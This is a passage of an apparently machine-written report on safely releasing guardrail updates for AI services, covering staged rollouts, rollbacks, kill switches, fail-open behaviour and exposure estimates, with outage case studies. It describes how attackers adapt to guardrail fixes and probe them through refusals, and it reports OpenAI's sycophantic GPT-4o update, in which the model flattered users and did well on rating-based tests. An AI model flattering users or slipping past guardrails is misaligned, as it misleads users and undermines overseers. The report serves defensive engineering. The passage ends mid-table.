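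Shadow mode does better because it covers all 100 attempts a day. It works best for a narrow mitigation. If a new rule flags only 60 requests a day that the old controls passed, staff can read all of them and count the attacks. If a retrained guardrail newly flags 30,000 requests a day, staff would struggle to find the same attacks among the harmless messages.

Operators therefore have to test protection offline, on the observed attacks, on variants kept out of training and with fresh attempts by red teamers. Cunningham and colleagues separated the two measurements in this way, and each showed something the other could not:

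| Guardrail | Share of production traffic flagged | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier two-stage classifier | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final system with a probe | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The earlier guardrail flags fewer production requests, so an operator who looked only at production traffic would prefer it. The final one may be harder to jailbreak. Red teamers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on it and five in 569,000 on the earlier one, but chance could easily produce that gap. The final system also needed about an eighth as much computing, which is a stronger reason to choose it.

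### Who gets the change first

Random assignment gives the cleanest comparison. The operator should assign people instead of single requests, so that the assistant does not answer someone's question in the morning and refuse it in the afternoon.

Releasing to one region first is simple to run and limits any damage to that region. But Portugal's traffic differs from Spain's in language and habits, so the operator has to compare the region with its own earlier traffic or keep part of it on the old guardrail.

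Starting with low-risk users, such as the operator's own staff, limits the harm from wrongful blocks. But it leaves the customers with the most to lose from the attack unprotected the longest, and staff may not use the assistant the way customers do. When the attack is severe, the operator can reverse the order, starting with accounts that can move money or have recently triggered other alarms, and accept more wrongful blocks among them.

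Wider cohorts reveal problems in segments too small for the first canary to measure quickly. If Portuguese messages make up 0.2% of traffic, a 1% canary gets 200 of them a day and takes more than eleven days to detect a doubled flag rate among them. A 10% cohort takes a little over one day. Cloudflare's *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* describes how the company checks for such problems by comparing the new model with the previous one on narrow segments of traffic at each step of the rollout.

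Meanwhile, attacks on everyone outside the cohort still work. With a 1% canary, about 49.5 of the 50 successful attacks a day would continue. Attackers may also notice that some accounts refuse a request that others accept. When the new guardrail covers 90% of accounts, an attacker with 20 randomly assigned accounts has an 88% chance of having at least one on the old version. Attackers can also study the new guardrail in the canary and prepare a way around it before it reaches everyone.

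Operators can make this harder by assigning whole organisations, or all accounts that share payment details, to the same version. They can also keep each assignment fixed across logins and move quickly through the last steps, when keeping the remaining users on the old version protects few ordinary users from a faulty update but still helps an attacker.

Some customers may still lack a mitigation after the operator considers its release complete. Cloudflare's *Machine Learning models* explains how business customers can turn on automatic updates to its bot detection. Those who leave them off can remain on an older model, which keeps their exposure window open.

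### Cisco's two release paths

Swanda and colleagues built a release platform at Cisco around versions that nobody can edit. A new guardrail version goes into production beside the old one, and a router sends each customer's requests to one of them, so installing a version changes nothing for customers until Cisco moves them to it. Engineers can ship urgent software fixes while the slower checks on a new classifier continue.

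Pattern-matching rules go through a faster release process. Cisco first scans every prompt in its database with the new rules and inspects what changed. It then runs a large set of prompts through the complete guardrail in a staging environment. Since the classifiers have not changed, the platform reuses their stored scores, so this step is quick and takes little compute. Finally, Cisco releases the rules gradually to customers, with shadow mode as an option. Swanda and colleagues accept the lighter process because a rule's effect on the overall flag rate is easier to predict than a classifier's.

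New classifiers, and changes to the logic that combines classifiers and rules, take several days to weeks to release. Cisco's threat analysts and the classifier's owners compare the old and new versions on selected prompts. If they find a systematic error, such as a type of harmless message that the new version keeps flagging, they can write a rule to correct it before the release goes further. Shadow mode is compulsory for these releases, and customers then move to the new version gradually. The release gates cover the false-positive rate at the operating point, the share of attacks caught and the change in the flag rate.

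Those gates depend on accurate labels. Swanda and colleagues warn that the labels for harmless prompts must have a lower error rate than the false-positive rate the operator wants to achieve. A guardrail that wrongly flags 0.1% of a million harmless prompts makes 1,000 mistakes. If 1% of those prompts are mislabelled, the 10,000 labelling mistakes make it impossible to identify the guardrail's errors.

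Some customers do not let Cisco analyse their prompts, so Cisco has to use synthetic or previously captured prompts instead, which brings back the weakness of replay. Swanda and colleagues say the platform has proved effective in production, but they do not publish the gate limits or how many releases the gates stopped. Their paper is therefore better evidence of how to build such a platform than of how many failures it prevents.

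### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, although the update had passed a staged process. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

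Before launch, OpenAI tested the update on stored datasets, ran safety evaluations and had experts talk to the model. It also ran a small A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen groups of users. The results on the stored datasets looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and launched the update.

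The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

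The A/B test probably could not have caught this fault at any sample size. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The update's training had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings, which OpenAI acknowledges can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on the test, and a larger canary would have made the favourable result more certain.

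If the gates between stages of a guardrail rollout count only blocked requests and complaints, a guardrail that has stopped catching attacks will pass, because both counts fall. The operator needs a lower limit on flagged requests as well as an upper one, and a set of known attacks that the new version must catch.

OpenAI also found that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. An operator who tests a new classifier, threshold and safety instruction separately should therefore also test them together before the canary starts.

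Since then, OpenAI has committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence against the model is a proxy measure or testers' judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. Because the new tests cover only sycophancy, OpenAI depends on testers to notice faults it doesn't yet know about, and on managers who are willing to delay a launch because of them.

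## Rollback, and what happens when a protective update is broken

OpenAI needed about a day to return ChatGPT to its earlier model. A broken rule or data file can cause damage in seconds, because operators send out such updates through channels designed to be fast. The best public accounts of these failures come from companies that protect websites and office computers. Their faulty updates included a classifier's input file, a firewall setting and a set of attack patterns, all similar to the updates that AI operators send out in a hurry.

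### What a rollback needs

To undo a bad update, an operator needs a stored copy of a version that worked (the *last-known-good* version), a trigger for restoring it, and a way to deliver it that does not depend on the broken system.

The stored copy can also be faulty. Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering websites and applications, releases customers' settings in stages and checks for errors and delays at each stage. When settings passed every check, the system saved them as the last-known-good version. On October 29, 2025, faulty settings passed all the checks because the crash they caused came later, during a memory clean-up. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla explain in *Azure Front Door* (2025) that by then the faulty settings had also overwritten the last-known-good copy.

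According to InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025), Microsoft began deploying a last-known-good configuration at 17:40 UTC, and customers did not fully recover until 00:05. Crashed servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of settings from scratch, which took about 4.5 hours. Microsoft's first review, quoted by InfoQ, attributed the outage to a defect that let the release bypass its safety checks, but Tiwari and colleagues, writing in December, say that the checks ran and passed.

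Microsoft's servers now finish processing new settings before they report themselves healthy, and staff can restore any earlier version of those settings. Guardrail operators also need versions older than the previous one, because a fault that affects a small segment of traffic can take days to appear, and the previous version may have the same fault.

Cloudflare's process for software releases is a useful model for triggering a rollback. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that each team writes down in advance which measurements show that a release has failed and what to do about it. If a step of the release fails, the rollback starts automatically. Some teams set strict limits and accept more false alarms. False alarms do little harm in ordinary software releases, but rolling back a good mitigation exposes the system to the attack again, so someone should review each automatic rollback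 promptly.

In July 2019, a new firewall rule used up the processing power of Cloudflare's web servers worldwide. Staff could not log in to the internal control panel because the login system ran on the network that had failed. Some had also lost access because a security feature disabled accounts that rarely used the panel. Staff had to use a bypass that few had practised (Graham-Cumming, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, 2019). The bank could likewise be unable to withdraw a faulty rule if its release tool checked employees' identities through the gateway that the rule was blocking.

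### Kill switches

A *kill switch* turns off one component immediately without restoring an earlier version. In 2019, Cloudflare's rollback plan required building the complete firewall twice, which would have taken too long, so engineers switched the firewall off worldwide. Traffic recovered within two minutes, and Cloudflare's other protections kept running. Engineers then tested the repair in one city and turned the firewall back on 43 minutes later.

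Google used a kill switch on June 12, 2025, after a faulty policy crashed the service that checks requests to Google Cloud against customers' quotas. According to a copy of Google's report on the status page of Ventrata, a ticketing-software company, Google had released the code for a new kind of policy check region by region in May. No policy used the check during that rollout, and the first policy to use it contained blank fields that the code could not handle.

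Google had built a "red button" switch to turn the new check off. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed the switch within 40, according to Cyber Security News. In its report, quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google said that a feature flag would have caught the fault before release. A feature flag lets engineers turn on a new function for one group at a time, which limits the damage before anyone needs the switch.

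Turning off a guardrail stops it from wrongly blocking customers but also from catching attacks. The bank should therefore have a separate switch for each rule and classifier, so that it can turn off a faulty one and leave the rest on. It should also log each shutoff and make it expire, because a guardrail turned off in an emergency could otherwise stay off for months.

### Failing open, closed or stale

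Suppose the bank's guardrail cannot read a new threshold file. If it *fails open*, the assistant answers every message without screening. If it *fails closed*, the assistant refuses every message. If it *fails stale*, the guardrail keeps using the last file that worked.

Failing stale is usually the best choice, because customers notice nothing and the guardrail still stops the attacks it already covered. But a new mitigation has no effect on a server still using the old file, so the operator should raise an alarm when a file is older than expected.

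Old data can also be dangerous. If a customer finds a fraudster among their saved payees and deletes the entry, a stale list would still allow payments to that account. The bank should refuse payments once the list passes a certain age. A stale guardrail probe is also unsafe after a model update, so the last-known-good version should include the model, probe and threshold together.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025

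Cloudflare's bot detector reads a file that lists its *features*, the request traits it uses to score how likely a request is to be automated. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network at once. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the detector has to change quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly.

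At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query for a table's column names did not specify a database, so after the change it also returned columns from a second copy of the table. These duplicate features pushed the file past the detector's limit of 200. The detector normally used about 60 features, and the limit existed because the software set aside memory for them in advance. Prince says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, so his account does not fully explain how the file passed 200.

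Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its *proxy*, the software that handles their traffic, to a new one. The new version crashed when it read the oversized file, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers' bot-blocking rules turned away real visitors. This failure, like the empty scores in Leong's test, is a reason to record a missing score as missing instead of treating it as a verdict.

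Prince gives the start of the failures as 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, saw errors from about 11:30. The database change was still spreading across the cluster, so the query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good one otherwise. As a result, Cloudflare's network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company had recently faced very large ones. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' servers, happened to fail at the same time.

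At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by moving two affected services to an older version of the proxy. By 13:37, they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24, they stopped producing new files and tested an older one, and at 14:30 they sent the older file to the whole network. Most traffic then recovered, about three hours after the failures began, but the last services did not recover until 17:06. *Code Orange* puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes and does not explain the difference.

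It took more than two hours to work out what to restore and six minutes to send the good file. A rollback triggered by the rise in errors could have started before anyone knew the cause. It would also have had to stop the query, because otherwise the next bad file would have replaced the restored one within minutes.

### Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall keeps part of each request in memory for inspection. To protect more customers, engineers were increasing the size of that part from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and they released the change gradually.

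An internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch. The switch used a separate configuration system, which sent the change to every server within seconds.

Cloudflare had used the kill switch many times, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped those rules, but later code still tried to read their results and crashed because there were none. Cloudflare (2025) says the error had gone undetected for many years. The error affected only customers on the old proxy who used a standard set of firewall rules, but they accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP (web) traffic.

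The change went out at 08:47 and had reached every server by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic recovered at 09:12, 25 minutes after the change went out. This time the cause was easier to find, because the failure followed a single change and did not come and go.

The tool that engineers turned off runs new rules on traffic before Cloudflare makes them public, much like shadow mode. The 2019 firewall rule was also running in a mode that only logged matches, but examining every request was enough to exhaust the servers. A control in shadow mode can therefore take down the machines it shares with live traffic, even though its verdicts don't block anyone. Operators should start shadow mode on a small share of traffic, limit how much computing power the new control can use, and test turning it off.

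### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software had failed in a similar way a year earlier. The company released the software in stages but sent new attack patterns to all customers at once so that it could respond quickly to threats. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of pattern had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Early patterns accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value, and the tests and first releases succeeded.

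On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a pattern that did need the last value. The software tried to read it from memory beyond the end of its data, and Windows crashed. The company withdrew the pattern after 78 minutes, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then, more than 8 million computers were restarting in a loop, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports. Withdrawing the pattern protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones already crashing. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers were connected to CrowdStrike again. The company now releases patterns in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

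CrowdStrike's faulty code had been on customers' computers for almost five months before it failed. Google's had been in service for two weeks, and the code behind Cloudflare's December outage for years. In each case, a new setting or data file made the code run in a way it never had before. A staged software release tests only the code that runs during that release. If an operator adds support for a new kind of guardrail rule, the canary should include at least one rule of that kind, and the first real rules should also go out in stages.

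### Whether instant release was worth the risk

Cloudflare had good reasons to act quickly. Graham-Cumming writes that attackers pick up published examples of a new vulnerability, so a firewall company has to act before its customers can repair their own systems. In May 2019, Cloudflare used its instant channel to protect customers against a serious vulnerability in Microsoft's SharePoint software.

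But the changes that caused the outages were not urgent. Graham-Cumming writes that the 2019 rule was routine. The November file was an automatic refresh, and an older file would at worst have made bot detection a little less accurate. In December, the urgent React protection was already going out gradually, and the change that broke the network only turned off a tool. After 2019, Cloudflare promised staged releases for firewall rules, with an emergency path for active attacks, but six years later its general configuration system still sent changes everywhere at once. *Code Orange* concedes that near-instant release is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

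Microsoft releases comparable data much more slowly. Tiwari and colleagues say that Azure Front Door's attack signatures and lists of suspicious addresses go out daily in several stages, with more than 12 hours of waiting. Customers' own settings used to reach the whole network in 5 to 10 minutes, but Microsoft increased that to about 45 minutes after the October outages.

If the hypothetical assistant faces 50 successful attacks a day, releasing a mitigation an hour sooner prevents about two of them. A three-hour outage would stop 1.25 million requests. If one instant release in 1,000 caused such an outage, the operator would lose an average of 1,250 requests per release, or about 600 for each attack prevented. If the attack were spreading and succeeded 5,000 times a day, the loss would fall to about six requests per attack prevented. An instant channel therefore makes sense for severe or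 fast-growing attacks, as long as ordinary updates cannot use it.

Staged release does not prevent every outage, as Azure's delayed crash showed. The emergency path also needs checks. On October 9, 2025, engineers doing a manual clean-up bypassed the Azure protection system that had blocked some faulty data. The data spread and disrupted about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft has since closed the bypass and sends clean-up work through the same stages as other changes.

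### The redesign of Cloudflare's releases

Cloudflare finished a large redesign in spring 2026. Most of its internal configuration changes now go out in waves, with health checks between waves and an automatic rollback if a check fails. A new system called Snapstone packages each change for this process, whether it is a data file like the one in November or a switch like the one in December. Teams can apply the same protection to any other risky kind of setting.

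Cloudflare also changed how its servers handle an unreadable file. They keep using the old one if they can. If there is no old file, each product fails open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service is better than no service. Cloudflare chose to fail open for bot detection, so customers' websites would stay up without bot scores.

The company has split some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. When it updates the service that runs customers' programs, it starts with free customers and updates the most critical groups last and more slowly. It started more than 50 releases of that service in one week. A release that broke traffic should affect only a small share of free customers before the rollback.

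To prepare its staff for failures that lock them out of their own tools, Cloudflare built backup ways to log in to 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. It also put its engineering rules in a single collection and uses AI reviewers to check all its code against them. One rule forbids the programming shortcut that made the new proxy crash in November instead of handling the error.

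Cloudflare says this work would have avoided both outages, which is plausible because both faults caused obvious errors soon after release, and health checks detect such errors well. Its announcement does not give the number of bad releases Snapstone has stopped, so there is little evidence yet of how it handles faults that appear slowly. An operator who copied this design for a guardrail would also need to add known attacks to the health checks.

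### Whether a safety guardrail should fail open

Several AI products fail open by default. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if the filter for its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response has the usual success code, with an error message in one of its fields. Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models, can continue without the company's Model Armor guardrail if the guardrail is unavailable, according to Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*. LiteLLM, a gateway for calling models, instead blocks requests when Model Armor returns an error, unless the operator changes a setting.

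The case for failing open is strong when few requests are harmful and each one does little damage. If 100 in every million requests to the assistant are harmful and the guardrail normally catches 75% of them, a three-hour outage would let through about 94 harmful requests that the guardrail would have stopped. Failing closed would block all 1.25 million requests made in those three hours to stop those 94, some of which the model would refuse anyway because of its training.

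The figure of 94 holds only if attackers behave as usual, and they may not if they learn that the guardrail is off. If harmful requests rose a hundredfold, about 9,400 would get through. Attackers might also cause the failure themselves. If the guardrail fails open under heavy load, anyone who can overload it can turn it off. A website faces this risk too, but an unscreened bot usually does less lasting harm than a fraudulent payment or a usable weapon recipe.

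Operators can choose a different response to a broken update for each control, based on how much harm one missed attack could do and whether anyone could undo that harm.

| Control that fails, with no earlier version available | Reasonable fallback |
|---|---|
| Guardrail against insults | Answer, and screen the conversation later |
| Guardrail against prompt injection | Answer without tools and without reading outside emails or web pages |
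| Rule limiting payments | Refuse payments and send customers to the bank's app |
| Guardrail against weapons content | Block the affected subjects, or pass the conversation to a less capable model |

The fallback for prompt injection keeps the assistant useful while removing most of what an attacker could gain. It works only if the gateway turns the tools off, rather than an instruction to the model. The fallback for weapons content needs a way to recognise the subject when the main guardrail is down. A simple pattern-matching rule could do this, although it would block many harmless questions.

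If a control fails open, the operator has to know. Microsoft advises developers to check each response for the error message, since an application that looks only at the success code will treat unscreened answers as screened. The operator should count skipped checks separately from "harmless" verdicts and raise an alarm when the count rises. Once the guardrail works again, it can score the stored conversations it missed to identify accounts that took advantage of the failure, though this can't undo a harmful answer.

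OpenAI's guardrails library for developers defaults to "fail-safe" mode, which lets a request continue if a guardrail cannot run. The stricter "fail-secure" mode raises an error instead. A developer at the bank could easily assume from the name that "fail-safe" blocks the request. The bank can check what its assistant does by turning off the guardrail in a test copy and sending it a known attack.

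## How fast the loop runs and how much exposure it removes

A faster repair stops more attacks but leaves less time to find faults in the repair itself. To weigh this tradeoff, an operator can estimate how many attacks get through while the repair is under way.

### From hours to attacks

expected successful attacks = attempts per hour × success rate × hours exposed

The hypothetical assistant receives 100 attempts a day at the new attack, and half succeed, or about 2.1 an hour. Sangfor's staff needed 40 to 90 hours to cover a new threat by hand, and the company's automated pipeline, SESG, needs 16 to 24 hours. At the midpoints of those ranges, about 135 attacks would succeed before the manual fix (65 hours) and about 42 before the automated one (20 hours).

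This comparison starts after someone has noticed the attack, and noticing can take much longer than repairing. Webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that KnownHost, a hosting company, saw attempts to exploit a flaw in the website management software cPanel on February 23, 2026, about 64 days before cPanel warned the public. Other public statements do not fully match that date.

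| Time to notice | Successful attacks, manual fix | Successful attacks, automated fix | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 42 | 69% |
| One week | 485 | 392 | 19% |
| 64 days | 3,335 | 3,242 | 3% |

The automated fix prevents about 94 attacks in every row, but this makes little difference when the problem has gone unnoticed for 64 days. An operator in that position would gain more from better monitoring than from faster training.

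The formula assumes a steady rate of attempts. If attempts double every day as word of the attack spreads, about 400 attacks succeed in 65 hours and about 56 in 20 hours, so the faster fix prevents 86% of the 400.

A fix has to be effective as well as quick. Suppose a hasty fix lets through 20 attacks a day and a careful one, ready 45 hours later, lets through 5. The hasty fix prevents about 56 attacks in those 45 hours. If it then stays in place, it lets through 15 more attacks a day than the careful one would, which cancels the gain in less than four days. The operator should therefore replace the hasty fix as soon as the careful one is ready.

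### What staged release costs

The operator can add up the cost of releasing in stages in hours of full exposure:

cost of staging = Σ (1 − share of traffic covered) × hours at that stage

| Stage | Hours | Share still exposed | Full-exposure hours | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% canary | 6 | 99% | 5.9 | 12 |
| 10% cohort | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 11 |
| 50% cohort | 6 | 50% | 3.0 | 6 |
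| Total | 18 | | 14.3 | 30 |

Shadow mode lets through more attacks per hour because the control being tested blocks none of them, and a week of it would let through 350. An operator who wants to see a full week of traffic can first release a narrow rule against the attack and then run the retrained classifier in shadow mode behind it. If the rule stops 70% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, about 105 get through that week.

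Releasing to everyone at once would prevent the 30 attacks in the table, but a faulty update would then reach everyone too. Skipping the stages pays if

attacks prevented × harm per attack > chance of a bad update × harm of a bad update

This chance covers only faults that the stages would have caught. Under the earlier assumption about outages, an instant release stops an average of 1,250 requests. That is about 42 for each of the 30 attacks, so skipping the stages is worthwhile if one successful attack does more harm than 42 stopped requests.

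Milder faults can do more harm in total than outages because they are more common. Suppose one in 20 retrained guardrails wrongly blocks an extra 1% of requests for a day before anyone notices. That adds an average of 5,000 blocked requests per release and raises the break-even from 42 to about 210.

Shortening the stages is often better than skipping them. One hour at each stage adds 2.4 full-exposure hours, or about five attacks. An hour at 1% is long enough to catch a guardrail that flags twice as many requests as before, because the sequential test described earlier needs about 43 minutes to detect that change. Skipping the short stages would prevent about five attacks, but counting outages alone, it would be worthwhile only if each attack did more harm than 250 stopped requests.

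Staged rollout lets through far more attacks in the kind of emergency that justifies an instant release. At 5,000 successful attacks a day, six-hour stages let through about 3,000 attacks and one-hour stages about 500. Even with an instant release, the operator should keep the change narrow, replay it on logged traffic first and have a rollback ready.

If each successful attack costs a customer €900, 30 of them cost €27,000. The bank can instead stop the losses by turning off payments through the assistant with a switch it has already tested, then release the new guardrail in stages at a normal pace. Customers can pay through the bank's app until the release is complete.

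### What developers have published

SESG's 16-to-24-hour figure excludes both discovery and release review. Ming and colleagues write that SESG's pace now depends on how quickly new threats surface and pass that review. They say the full manual cycle, from discovery to release, took from a few days to a couple of weeks, but they give no equivalent figure for the automated cycle.

Automated rounds reportedly took roughly a fifth as long as manual ones, but based on the published ranges, the ratio could be anywhere from 18% (the fastest automated round against the slowest manual one) to 60% (the slowest automated round against the fastest manual one).

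Hours per round also leave out a benefit that may be larger, which is that the team can handle more threats. Sangfor had 15 new threats to cover in two months, and its staff could handle at most four a month by hand. Even if they had noticed all 15, at least seven would still have been waiting at the end. If each of those let through 50 attacks a day, the backlog would allow 350 a day. The backlog grows every month that threats arrive faster than the team can close them, however quickly it handles each one.

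At Anthropic, building and evaluating a new classifier takes under three hours of a response that can last 1 to 10 days, so faster training would save little time.

For prompt injection, OpenAI has given no comparable time for its Atlas loop.

### How quickly attackers move

On July 17, 2026, the developers of WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, released an emergency fix for a weakness that let anyone take over a standard site without a password. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting the weakness about 90 minutes later, a figure that comes from Patchstack, a company that sells protection for WordPress sites. Jong's *Ninety minutes* (2026) reports that Patchstack blocked more than 65,000 attempts in the days after the announcement.

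Another security company, Imunify360, learned of the weakness late that Friday and had firewall rules running on every server it protects by Saturday morning, about 12 hours later. Its *wordpress core rce wp2shell our weekend waf response* also reports that staff refined the rules the same day, partly because of a problem with legitimate traffic. By the company's account, the heaviest attacks built up over the following days, so the rules missed the first attempts but were in place for most of them.

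The time to the first attack is therefore a poor guide to exposure. The formula uses the number of attempts in every hour, so a 12-hour response can prevent most of the harm even if the first attempt comes after 90 minutes. Exposure also differed between sites. A full takeover required two flaws together, and sites on WordPress 6.8 had only one of them, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

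Attackers can learn a lot from a public software fix, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Retraining a private guardrail reveals much less, since attackers can only send it prompts and see which ones it now blocks.

### The PHP2Shell emergency

Researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers planned a coordinated release of the fixes, but information leaked first, so in October 2026 defenders had to act quickly before they had a fix.

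Most of the times below come from *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* covers Amazon's observations, and Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* gives the date of the first report.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif, a security company, reports the problem to PHP's developers |
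| October 17 | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit it |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers leak, without technical details |
| October 20, 19:30 | PHP's developers announce the coming fix and move it forward by a day |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, then deletes it |
| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first tool named after the flaws |
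| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes fixed versions too early |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the fixes |

The PHP fix came 71 days after the first report. The developers had known about the underlying fault since 2024, but work on it kept stalling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. The foundation that maintains PHP has one full-time employee.

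Amazon does not know how the attacker of October 17 learned about the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real website. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and later millions.

ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who could not install the fix to go offline. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia took sites down. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its own guidance. Failing closed ended these organisations' exposure at once but cut off their users.

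Hosting companies patched quickly but kept some checks. Webglobe, which runs 1,200 servers, says it updated the supported versions of PHP in about three hours, but the oldest versions took until the next day because its staff had to write those fixes themselves (Lupa.cz, *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*). OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes an update of 5,000 servers covering fifteen versions of PHP, with tests and a double review before release.

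The rollout was far slower across the whole internet. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports data from the internet-scanning company Censys. After nearly a week, 11.2 million of the PHP services that disclose their version were running a fixed one, and 32.5 million were not. Upgrades surged for two days, then fell sharply. The number of vulnerable services is uncertain because some suppliers fix old versions without changing the version number, and over 60 million services disclose no version.

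### Millions of attempts and few break-ins

Many of the reported "attacks" were harmless. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and about a third came from tools that described themselves as defensive. Defenders had also shared two traffic patterns for spotting PHP2Shell, but in the hour that Fastly checked, 98.6% of the matches for one pattern and 99.9% for the other came from attacks on a different flaw.

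Webglobe received thousands of related requests, but its technical director, Matúš Kosa, said it would have been untrue to write that the company had repelled thousands of attacks, because most were scans. The security company Sophos reported a successful break-in but withdrew the claim on October 22, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*.

Only a few real break-ins followed. In the best-documented case, a suspected Chinese group combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and a firewall management server. Palo Alto's researchers said that about 0.02% of the company's customer devices had been exposed in this way (Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks*). Arghire (2026) reported on October 30 that no WordPress site had been compromised (*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls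 but Fail Against WordPress*). About three weeks after the fix, a security consultant told ITPro that he had seen no evidence of mass exploitation, though earlier break-ins might still come to light.

Fast repairs probably do not explain most of this good outcome. Censys found that about three-quarters of the services that reported their version were still vulnerable after a week, yet mass exploitation did not follow. Experts quoted by ITPro point instead to how hard the flaws were to exploit outside a demonstration. In the exposure formula, the success rate was close to zero, so even millions of attempts and many exposed hours produced few successful attacks.

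A jailbreak is different because anyone can copy a prompt that works half the time. The number of attempts is therefore a much better guide to harm, and the hours before a fix matter more. But the operator of an AI service can update its own guardrail for all traffic in minutes, while PHP's developers had to wait for millions of server owners to update. The operator's update does not reach customers who stay on an older guardrail or people who run a downloaded model themselves.

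### Attackers who adapt to each fix

The calculations so far assume that a fix ends the attack. Attackers can instead find a way around it, which opens a new exposure window. If each repair takes R hours and attackers need D hours to get around it, the system is exposed for this share of the time:

share of time exposed = R / (R + D)

| Repair time | Attackers need 5 days | Attackers need 12 hours |
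|---|---|---|
| 65 hours | 35% | 84% |
| 20 hours | 14% | 63% |

If each day of exposure allows 50 successful attacks, the faster loop prevents a little over 300 attacks a month in both columns. About 940 a month still succeed when attackers adapt in 12 hours.

The share of time exposed depends only on the ratio of R, the time to build a fix, to D, the time it lasts, so doubling D helps as much as halving R. If an operator spends 30 hours instead of 20 on a broader fix that lasts five days instead of 12 hours, the share falls from 63% to 20%. Training on many generated variants of an attack, as Peng and colleagues did, can make a fix last longer.

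How long attackers need to defeat a fix is harder to establish. Fastly saw one tool go from version 4.0 to 7.2 in about eleven hours, and warns that rules based on tools' self-reported names go out of date within a day. But that tool only listed PHP versions, so its pace is weak evidence of how fast attackers can defeat a real fix.

A mitigation can even help attackers. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues that attackers can test which requests a new rule blocks, work out what it looks for and find what it misses. Fastly was criticising another vendor for switching on its protection before the agreed date, so it had a commercial reason to object. The argument still applies to guardrails, since every refusal gives an attacker information about what is blocked. Shadow mode avoids the problem because it does not change the answers attackers see.

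Defenders can also discover that their fix was incomplete. Two days after releasing the PHP fixes, the developers advised some sites to turn off a feature because there was another, though unlikely, way for attackers to run code on their servers.

### Measured times and estimated benefits

The published times measure different things, and most come from companies describing their own work.

| Published time | What it covers |
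|---|---|
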